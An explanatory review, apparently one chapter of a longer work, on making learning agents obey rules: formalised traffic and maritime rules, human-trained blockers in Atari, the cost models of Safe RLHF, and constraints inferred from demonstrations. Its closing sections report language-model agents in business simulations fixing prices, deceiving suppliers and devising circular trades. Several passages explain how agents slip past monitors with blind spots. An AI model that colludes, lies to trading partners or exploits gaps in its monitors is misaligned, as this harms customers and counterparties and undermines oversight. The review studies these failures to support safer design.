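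The proof shows that the checked agents obey the formulas, but not that they will avoid every collision, because no controller is guaranteed to escape every emergency. Their clean record over 6,000 test trips is still strong evidence, though only for encounters between two ships on open water.

### Three rules from the Highway Code

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026), Dagda, Asodia and colleagues trained a model to set a car's throttle and steering from a camera image. They chose three principles from the UK Highway Code: drive at a speed that suits the conditions, keep a safe distance, and give way to more vulnerable people.

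The model first learned to imitate an automated driver using about 20,000 simulated images. It then trained by reinforcement learning, proposing four actions for each image. A program predicted where each action would take the car a moment later and checked the result against the rules. The reward rose with the share of applicable rules that the action satisfied and fell with its distance from the automated driver's choice. This trained the model towards following the rules, but there was no shield to block bad actions.

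On about 3,600 test images, the violation rate fell from 7.07 per cent before this practice to 2.41 per cent with the best of three learning algorithms. The scores for the separate rules are more revealing. They run from −1, for a rule the model always breaks, to +1, for one it always obeys:

| Rule | Before practice | After practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.0 |
| Safe distance | 0.75 | about 0.80 |
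| Giving way | −1.0 | 1.0 |

The modest overall rate at the start did not show that the model always failed to give way. The model imitated an automated driver that reacted to red lights and obstacles ahead, and had not learned from it to slow down for pedestrians at a crossing. Safe distance hardly improved. A score of 0.80 still means that the model breaks the rule in about one in ten of the images where it applies.

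The model's actions also moved closer to the automated driver's, so Dagda and colleagues found no trade-off with driving skill. The average throttle error fell from 47 to 19 per cent. But the model never drove a car in this test, even in simulation, so there are no figures for journeys completed or time lost. Some loss is likely, because when going straight, the best version braked in 38.7 per cent of cases and accelerated in only 4 per cent, while the other two versions braked in about 30 per cent and accelerated in about 10 per cent.

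### Where the law gives no number

In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) called traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined" and translated a set of rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic. Much of this work involves choosing numbers that the law doesn't specify.

The COLREGS require every ship to keep to a safe speed, slow enough to stop or take effective action in the prevailing conditions. Krasowski and Althoff replace this with a fixed maximum speed. Their simulated ship can't exceed it, so they don't check whether agents follow the rule. An agent could sail at full speed through thick fog without breaking their version of the rule.

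The COLREGS also require crews to act in ample time and with due regard to good seamanship. The nearest equivalents in the formula are the 130-second deadline and the 20-degree turn, which has to be large enough for the other crew to notice. Krasowski and Althoff found no usable definition of minimising risk in the regulations for last-minute manoeuvres, so they wrote three emergency manoeuvres of their own. They can prove that one of these manoeuvres begins when it should, but not that it minimises the risk.

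Dagda and colleagues go further in defining safe speed. They set separate limits for the road layout, nearby road users, weather and visibility, and apply the lowest. For the safe distance, they multiply a basic stopping distance by the largest of several factors. Suppose the factor is 2 for a wet road and 1.5 for fog. The required distance on a wet road is then the same with or without fog, although a careful driver would leave more room in fog on a wet road than on a wet road alone.

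Other researchers use cruder thresholds. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) counts a simulated car as going fast above a speed of 25. The highway shield in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) enforces a gap of 20 metres, which is too short for two cars with equally good brakes travelling at 30 metres per second. If the front car brakes hard and the rear car responds a second later, the rear car covers 30 metres before it starts to slow. At 10 metres per second, a gap of 10 metres would be enough. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead calculate the gap from both cars' speeds and braking power and a reaction time.

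### Conflicting duties and lawful exceptions

Krasowski and Althoff prove that a ship never has two of the encounter duties at once when it meets only one other ship. With three ships, duties can conflict. Lercher and colleagues describe a ship that another is overtaking while a third approaches from starboard. It must hold its course for the overtaking ship and turn for the one to starboard. The COLREGS give priority to avoiding a collision, and allow a ship to depart from the other rules to escape immediate danger, but they don't specify which of the two duties takes precedence.

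Researchers commonly handle conflicts between rules with a rulebook, which *ScenicRules* (2026) defines as a set of objectives with an order of priority. The order can be partial. Lercher and colleagues treat one course of action as at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a more important one. Where the law doesn't rank two conflicting duties, neither choice beats the other, and regulators can add a priority later. In seven simulated encounters with two to four ships, their planning program could verify that every violation was either unavoidable or caused by a conflicting duty that ranked higher or wasn't ranked against the one violated. The program plans routes and does not learn, but a shield could use the same ranking.

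*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each road rule into a state machine with clocks and running several together to find conflicts between them before a vehicle encounters them.

Exceptions make traffic rules harder to write, but a rule without them would forbid lawful driving. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) starts from seven German motorway rules that Maierhofer, Althoff and others put into temporal logic in 2020, drawing on legislation and legal advice. One rule requires a safe distance from the vehicle in front. If another driver cuts in and leaves too little distance, the car has a set time to restore it. A monitor can apply this exception by recording when the other car cut in.

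A second rule forbids a car to drive faster than the traffic in the lanes to its left, except that it may pass queues and slow traffic at a slightly higher speed. Huang and colleagues had to drop some other exceptions because their recordings of real traffic contained no slip roads or broad lane markings. Their formula keeps the exception for queues but omits the speed condition, so a car could pass a traffic jam on the right at high speed without violating the formula.

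### Facts the sensors don't supply

A monitor can't judge reliably whether a rule has been broken if its information is wrong. Krasowski and Althoff assume that the agent knows the other ship's position, heading and speed without error. Yan and colleagues read the positions of nearby cars directly from the simulator, and their car's only sensor detects collisions. Some of the facts a monitor needs are hard to observe with any instrument. Under the COLREGS, a ship's duties depend partly on whether the other vessel is fishing or unable to manoeuvre, and a radar echo doesn't show either.

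Dagda and colleagues face this problem more directly because they use a second model to extract facts from each image, including whether a pedestrian is waiting to cross. If that model misses the pedestrian, the duty to give way never becomes active. The driving model then receives no penalty in training, and the test records no violation.

### Obeying the formula and missing the point

An agent that learns from a formula may satisfy it in ways its writers didn't intend. Dagda and colleagues' check for giving way tests whether the car starts to slow down. A car that touched the brakes and then drove over the crossing in front of a pedestrian could pass, so the perfect score for this rule is weaker evidence of giving way than it seems.

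The crossing formula has a similar gap. It requires the ship to be clear of a collision course at some moment between 60 and 200 seconds, but not to stay clear. An agent could turn 20 degrees, wait until it was clear, and swing back towards its target and into the other ship's path. The monitor would then start a new encounter with a new deadline, and only the emergency rule would limit the danger. An agent couldn't evade the rule by changing course every 50 seconds so that no crossing lasts a minute, because the program predicts whether a crossing will last.

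Compliance figures can mislead even when the agent exploits nothing, because a rule of the form "if A, then B" holds whenever A is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. In *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary agent that complied with the COLREGS on 95.7 per cent of its trips. But a duty to give way arose on only 21 per cent of the trips, and the agent complied on 78.3 per cent of those.

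Müller and colleagues gave their agents harder practice by using a search program to steer the other ship. The program looked for movements that were legal for that ship but led the agent to break a rule, and added these situations to the training. Compliance when a duty arose increased to about 90 per cent, but the share of trips that reached the target fell from 75.1 to about 45 per cent, a far greater loss than Krasowski and Althoff found. In the hardest encounters, these agents complied only about 72 per cent of the time when they had to give way, compared with 36 per cent for the ordinary agent.

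### The case for accepting approximations

Legislators also replace judgements with numbers. A speed limit is a rough substitute for careful driving. Drivers can obey it and still be reckless, but few people think roads would be safer without it.

People can also argue about a written threshold. A ship's officer who thinks 20 degrees is too small a turn can point to the number, and an engineer can change it and test the agent again. Nobody can do this with a preference encoded in a neural network's weights. But changing one threshold can make others unsuitable. Krasowski and Althoff warn that engineers have to tune the values by hand so that a ship can satisfy all the rules. For example, the ship has to detect a crossing early enough to finish its turn before an emergency begins.

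Engineers can also choose to err on the strict side. A ship that has to turn when it could lawfully have slowed down loses a little time, which most owners would accept to avoid a collision. The 20-metre gap shows that one number can be too strict in slow traffic and too lax in fast traffic, so a formula that accounts for the circumstances is usually worth the extra work.

The strongest reason to accept approximations of the rules at sea is that their failures are visible. If a threshold is badly wrong, ships collide or nearly collide, and researchers can count these events without relying on the formula. In Krasowski and Althoff's tests, unchecked agents collided on about 3 per cent of trips and checked agents on none, which supports the thresholds they chose even where the legal interpretation is debatable. A ban on selling while bids are open has no equally clear test, because honest bids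 can also cost other traders money.

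## Atari games and language models: limits learned from human judgements

People can often recognise a violation that they couldn't define. When nobody can write the rule down, a designer can instead collect human judgements, train a model to reproduce them, and use that model to constrain the agent. Byrd's recogniser learned from a program written to spoof, while other researchers have used people who watch the agent, compare its outputs or demonstrate the task themselves.

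### Four and a half hours of watching Atari

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues put a person between a learning agent and three Atari games. Nothing in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so they chose one for each game:

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Result with supervision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | The agent's paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
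| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Agents without supervision caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in every game.

For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and blocked each catastrophic action before it took effect. The program substituted a safe action, gave the agent a penalty and recorded the decision. The researchers then trained a neural network, the blocker, to copy the human's decisions, and the game ran at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours with only the blocker checking the agent's actions. A missed catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so they started with a threshold low enough to block anything even slightly suspicious, and raised it only until the agent could learn to play.

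For comparison, another agent had a human supervisor at first, but afterwards had only penalties to deter it from catastrophes. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. This agent caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised one, but the rate seemed to level off above zero in all three games.

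In Pong, even the agent with a blocker kept attempting catastrophes, about 12 times per 1,000 episodes, because it forgot what it had learned. When the researchers switched off its learning, the rate fell to 3 per 1,000, and to zero when they also stopped it from choosing actions at random. An agent that has learned to avoid a danger stops seeing examples of it, and later updates can overwrite what it learned. After the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing the catastrophic action still drifted between one in a billion and 30 per cent. A blocker that stays on permanently keeps these attempts from causing harm.

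### Catastrophes that a person can stop at the last moment

Saunders and colleagues used only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid just before they happened, so the supervisor only had to notice an imminent problem. In Pong, for example, a paddle about to enter the forbidden zone can still move up. But when the agent is about to lose a point, the paddle is often too far away to reach the ball, and the mistake came hundreds of frames earlier. To prevent lost points, the supervisor would have to be good at Pong and predict where each move would lead.

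The drone's shield dealt with early mistakes by working backwards through a model of the wind and the buildings, but a person watching a screen has no such calculation. Someone supervising a trading agent would have the same difficulty, because the first false bid looks like an honest one when the agent places it.

Supervision also takes a lot of time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time per decision × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

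In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. The untrained agent kept heading for the forbidden zone, so it attempted a catastrophe about once in 166 observations. Once it had learned to stay away, it did so only about once in 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would take about 110 days. A supervisor therefore has to wait longer for examples of catastrophes as the agent gets better at avoiding them. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, the researchers estimated that the work would take a year or more.

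### Dying for points

In Road Runner, a bird runs from a coyote. Learning agents tend to discover the strategy of dying on purpose, because a death at the right moment makes them repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on the harder Level 2.

An early version of the blocker kept the death rate low for most of the first 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote. The blocker, presumably trained on too few examples of that position, failed to block these deaths, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent. The agent explored at random and the reward reinforced a kind of death that the blocker had missed, so the agent didn't need a plan to deceive the blocker.

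The Pong blocker, by contrast, stopped every attempt by several other agents to enter the forbidden zone, including an agent that the researchers had trained to seek it out. A boundary at a fixed height on the screen is much easier to learn than all the ways the bird can run into the coyote.

### A cost model in place of a hazard sensor

A language model is a network that produces text, and harm in text is harder to spot than a paddle in the wrong place. Developers commonly train these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then trains to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In MDP terms, the prompt is the state and the response is the action.

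People who give one overall preference between two responses have to weigh helpfulness against harm. If a model is asked how to become a serial killer, for example, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two judgements. Its paid annotators first marked each response as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked pairs of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Annotators agreed on 69 per cent of the helpfulness judgements and 67 per cent of the safety judgements, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall preference.

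The helpfulness rankings train a reward model, R, and the safety judgements train a cost model, C. The probability that people will consider response A more harmful than response B is

σ(C(A) − C(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

If A scores 2 and B scores −1, the model predicts that 95 per cent of judgements will rate A as more harmful. Dai and colleagues use the safe and unsafe labels to set the zero point. They give a score of 0 to an imagined response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, and train the model to score unsafe responses above 0 and safe ones below it.

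In Safety Gym, the simulator measured harm by checking whether the robot was inside a marked circle. Here, the cost model measures harm instead. The Lagrangian method then uses its adjustable multiplier to maximise average R while keeping average C within a limit.

Dai and colleagues wanted to require C ≤ 0 for every response, but they considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. An average limit is weaker here than it was for the robots because the cost can be negative. If 90 per cent of responses score −5 and 10 per cent score +20, the average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one response in ten is seriously harmful. Designers can set the limit below zero, but very safe answers can still offset dangerous ones.

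Dai and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. On their evaluation prompts, annotators marked 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses as harmful and 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human comparisons also gave the final model higher scores on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, the gains mean that people would prefer the final model about 89 per cent of the time for helpfulness and 80 per cent for harmlessness. The researchers also tried subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, but none of the seven multiples they tested, from 0.01 to 100, matched the adjustable multiplier.

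The 2.45 per cent figure came from human judgements rather than the cost model, so it is better evidence than the scores of Byrd's guided agents, which came from the same recogniser that had guided them. It still covers only single questions and answers, on prompts the researchers chose.

In the first round, the cost model correctly classified 95.6 per cent of test responses as safe or unsafe. In the second, after the researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, its accuracy fell to 84.5 per cent, probably because the new examples were harder. In every round, it correctly identified the worse of two responses about three-quarters of the time.

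### Successors of 2025 and 2026

Later methods mostly keep the separate judgement of harm and change how the limit works. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to prompts with images. It updates the logarithm of the multiplier so that the multiplier can never reach zero. It also divides the combined training signal by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier doesn't produce huge updates. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty.

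*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three further successors. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high confidence. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs to address the problem of safe answers offsetting dangerous ones. SafeDPO turns the task into supervised learning, so developers don't need a reinforcement learning stage. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while the model generates text.

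These improve on a limit that, in the example above, allowed 10 per cent of responses to be harmful. But when a learned model measures the cost, even the strictest guarantee applies only to that model's score.

### Inferring a limit from people who obey it

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a limit from recordings of people who follow it, so nobody has to label anything if there are enough recordings. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this method with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes there are no constraints and looks for the reward that explains people's behaviour. The constrained version assumes the reward is known and looks for the constraints.

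Take a courier firm whose drivers could reach a customer in 10 minutes along Mill Lane but always take a 15-minute route around it. A common approach assumes that the probability of a route is proportional to

e^(reward of the route) × φ(route)

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that a neural network learns, and a low value means that the route is probably forbidden. If every minute costs 1 point and both routes are allowed, drivers should choose Mill Lane e⁵, or about 148, times as often as the longer route. A few drivers who all avoid it are therefore strong evidence of a limit. The program lowers φ for routes along Mill Lane, trains a policy under the new limit, compares it with the drivers again, and repeats this until the two match.

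The program can't tell from the routes what the limit is. Mill Lane may be closed to all traffic, or only to vans, or there may be a ban on turning into it from the main road. These rules fit the recordings equally well, but they differ on whether a cyclist or a driver coming from the other direction may use the lane. The drivers may also simply dislike the lane. And they never use a slower road, legal or not, so the recordings don't show whether it is legal.

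*Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a general version of this result. Under a standard assumption about how people randomise, their behaviour normally reveals their reward, apart from changes that would not affect what they do. Their behaviour no longer reveals it when a constraint stops them from acting as they otherwise would. Suppose one action earns 0 and another earns 2. An unconstrained person who follows the exponential rule above chooses the better action 88 per cent of the time. If a regulation allows it at most half the time, the person chooses it half the time. An unconstrained person who values the two actions equally behaves in the same way.

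Researchers therefore need an extra assumption to choose between the explanations:

- *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that most methods take the reward as known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the data. For Mill Lane, this could mean a ban on the lane and nothing else.
- *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method by Lindner and colleagues that treats anything outside the demonstrated behaviour as unsafe. The agent may only mix what the experts did. The method doesn't need the reward, and different experts can have different goals.

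Looking for the smallest set risks allowing something illegal that no driver had a reason to do. Lindner and colleagues' assumption risks forbidding safe behaviour that no driver showed, but that is usually the better mistake when a violation is serious. Varied demonstrations help with either assumption. If drivers with many different destinations all avoid Mill Lane, the reason is more likely to be a legal restriction than taste.

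The demonstrators also have to be good at the task. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method for learning limits on a total, such as the time a robot may spend in hazards. The paper warns that clumsy demonstrations would probably lead to the wrong limit, because the program would infer a constraint under which the clumsy behaviour was optimal.

For spoofing, the demonstrations would be the order records of honest traders. The useful ones would come from traders who could have profited from false bids but chose not to place any. Even these records don't contain the traders' intentions.

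### A miss rate of 1 per cent

A model that learns limits from blocked actions, comparisons or demonstrations makes mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes a million actions a year, one in 1,000 of them breaks a rule, and the model misses 1 per cent of violations. Of the 1,000 violations, 10 get through. The chance that any one action is an undetected violation is only one in 100,000, but over 100,000 actions there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one. If the model also flags 1 per cent of permitted actions, it produces 9,990 false alarms a year, so only about one flagged action in 11 is a real violation.

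The estimate of ten missed violations a year holds only if the misses are random. Suppose instead that there are 100 equally common ways to break the rule, and the model recognises all but one. It still misses 1 per cent of violations on a test set. An agent that tries these ways at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding the missed one within 100 attempts. That one brings profit while the others bring penalties, so the agent learns to favour it. If the agent eventually breaks the rule only in this way, all 1,000 violations get through each year, although the model would still score 99 per cent on the old test.

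A stricter threshold or a larger penalty won't help much, because the model gives an undetected violation the same low score as lawful conduct. The Road Runner agent found such a violation in the corner of the screen. The amount of harm depends on whether an undetected violation earns the agent more reward and how long the agent can search for one.

### Profitable vending machines and price-fixing

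Language-model agents that run businesses give the clearest recent examples of agents that avoid bankruptcy but still break rules. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gives each one $500 and a simulated vending machine, charges it $2 a day and scores it on its bank balance after a year. In early 2025, *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) reported that every model had runs that went wrong, for instance because it forgot its orders or misread a delivery schedule. The newer *Vending-Bench 2* lists an average final balance of about $15,515 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

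In the competitive version, usually four agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Their instructions are to operate profitably, and include nothing about honesty or competition law. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 agreed to coordinate prices with competitors and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 per cent. In its written reasoning, the agent called the arrangement collusion. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. In one run, Fable 5 had earlier described price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". If both models were equally prone to collude, chance alone would produce a gap this large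 about one time in ten.

Newer models behaved differently. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), none of the three models colluded and all made healthy profits, with average balances from $9,235 to $14,428. But all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

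The largest count comes from Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, a study that Andon Labs co-wrote. It covers 2,583 emails between agents running on 13 models. A language model classified the emails, and a program checked factual claims against the simulator's records. The researchers counted 12.6 per cent of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. About 65 per cent of those contained false claims and 21 per cent involved collusion. Some agents went bankrupt, but misaligned emails appeared in all 20 runs. More capable models were no better or worse than the others.

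It is less clear how much of this was deliberate. In an article from Harvard (2026), Eugene Soltes, who led another study of the same simulation, said the misconduct "was not an accident". Li and colleagues could confirm intent from the agents' reasoning in only 33 of 218 misaligned emails, mostly those about collusion, and in none of the 131 with false claims. They saw only summaries of the reasoning, so the true numbers may be higher. Many false claims could be errors, since agents rarely checked their facts before sending an email, even when they had a tool for it. Collusion is harder to explain as an error, because it involves proposing or accepting terms.

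These tests can't isolate the effect of a learned limit, because developers train such models with many methods at once and Andon Labs observed only the results. The models also often mentioned in their reasoning that the business was a simulation, so they might behave better with real customers. Fable 5 colluded and lied but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it, which suggests a gap in what the models had learned. Andon Labs speculates that the boundary depends on how easily somebody could detect the behaviour, not on how much harm it does.

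The same model, Fable 5, incurred no fines in *Business Arena* (2026), where a program fines agents that trade without the required approvals. A weaker model, MiniMax M2.5, averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. A missing approval is easy to detect, and the fine counts in the agent's results, much like a crash penalty.

*CoffeeBench* (2026) describes a violation closer to spoofing. Six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, in which companies sell to one another in a loop to inflate their revenue or net income. Each sale looks ordinary on its own. The trades could go ahead only if the other company agreed, and agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused.

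### Fresh labels, more judges and plain instructions

New labels help most when they cover the behaviour that the agent has moved to. For Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues went back through the blocker's 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels and retrained it. The death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The researchers only knew where to look because a death on the screen is obvious. If a missed violation leaves no visible trace, nobody has a reason to check the labels.

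Dai and colleagues built relabelling into their method. In each of three rounds, annotators judged responses from the latest version of the language model, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, the researchers also attacked the model with prompts designed to expose its weaknesses and added the successful ones to the data. They needed these prompts because the model had learned to handle most of the original safety prompts, which now produced few new examples of harm. The Pong supervisor would have had the same problem with a well-behaved agent. Dai and colleagues describe the cost of human feedback as substantial. Their experiment doesn't separate the effect of fresh labels from that of extra training.

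Using several judges catches more violations, as long as they make different mistakes. If two models each miss 1 per cent of violations independently, both miss only one in 10,000. Li and colleagues repeated their classification with models from two other companies. The three judges found misaligned content in 12.6, 11.5 and 10.4 per cent of emails, and at least one flagged 16.6 per cent, about a third more than the main judge alone. Most disagreements about the flagged emails arose because one judge had overlooked a claim that the program could have checked.

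Adding more judges doesn't remove errors they all share. All three judges found fewer violations than a human who labelled 50 of the emails. The main judge's first-stage results are consistent with catching four of the seven emails the human considered misaligned and wrongly flagging one of the other 43. With only seven cases, its true detection rate could be from about 18 to 90 per cent. The human was also one of the researchers and had written the definitions, so the comparison tests consistency more than accuracy.

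Telling the agent not to break the rule would be much cheaper. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tried this with language models that set prices. A profit gain of 0 means ordinary competition, and 1 means the profit of a perfect cartel:

| Instruction or benchmark | Average price | Profit gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | 1.473 | 0 |
| Perfect cartel | 1.925 | 1 |
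| Maximise profit | 1.669 | 0.442 |
| The same, with a warning that behaviour and thoughts will be monitored | 1.566 | 0.278 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.188 |
| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.068 | 0.013 |

The warning about monitoring reduced prices somewhat. The instruction to avoid collusion raised them almost to the level of a cartel, although the agents earned less. With a definition of a cartel added, the average price was higher than a cartel would charge.

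High prices also aren't always a sign of collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that collusion depends on how each agent would react if the other undercut it. In a cartel, the second agent responds with price cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. Two agents that have failed to find the competitive price may charge just as much without that threat. A judge that sees only the prices can't distinguish the two cases, however many labels it has learned from. In a simulation, a researcher can test for the threat by forcing one agent to cut its price and watching how the other responds.
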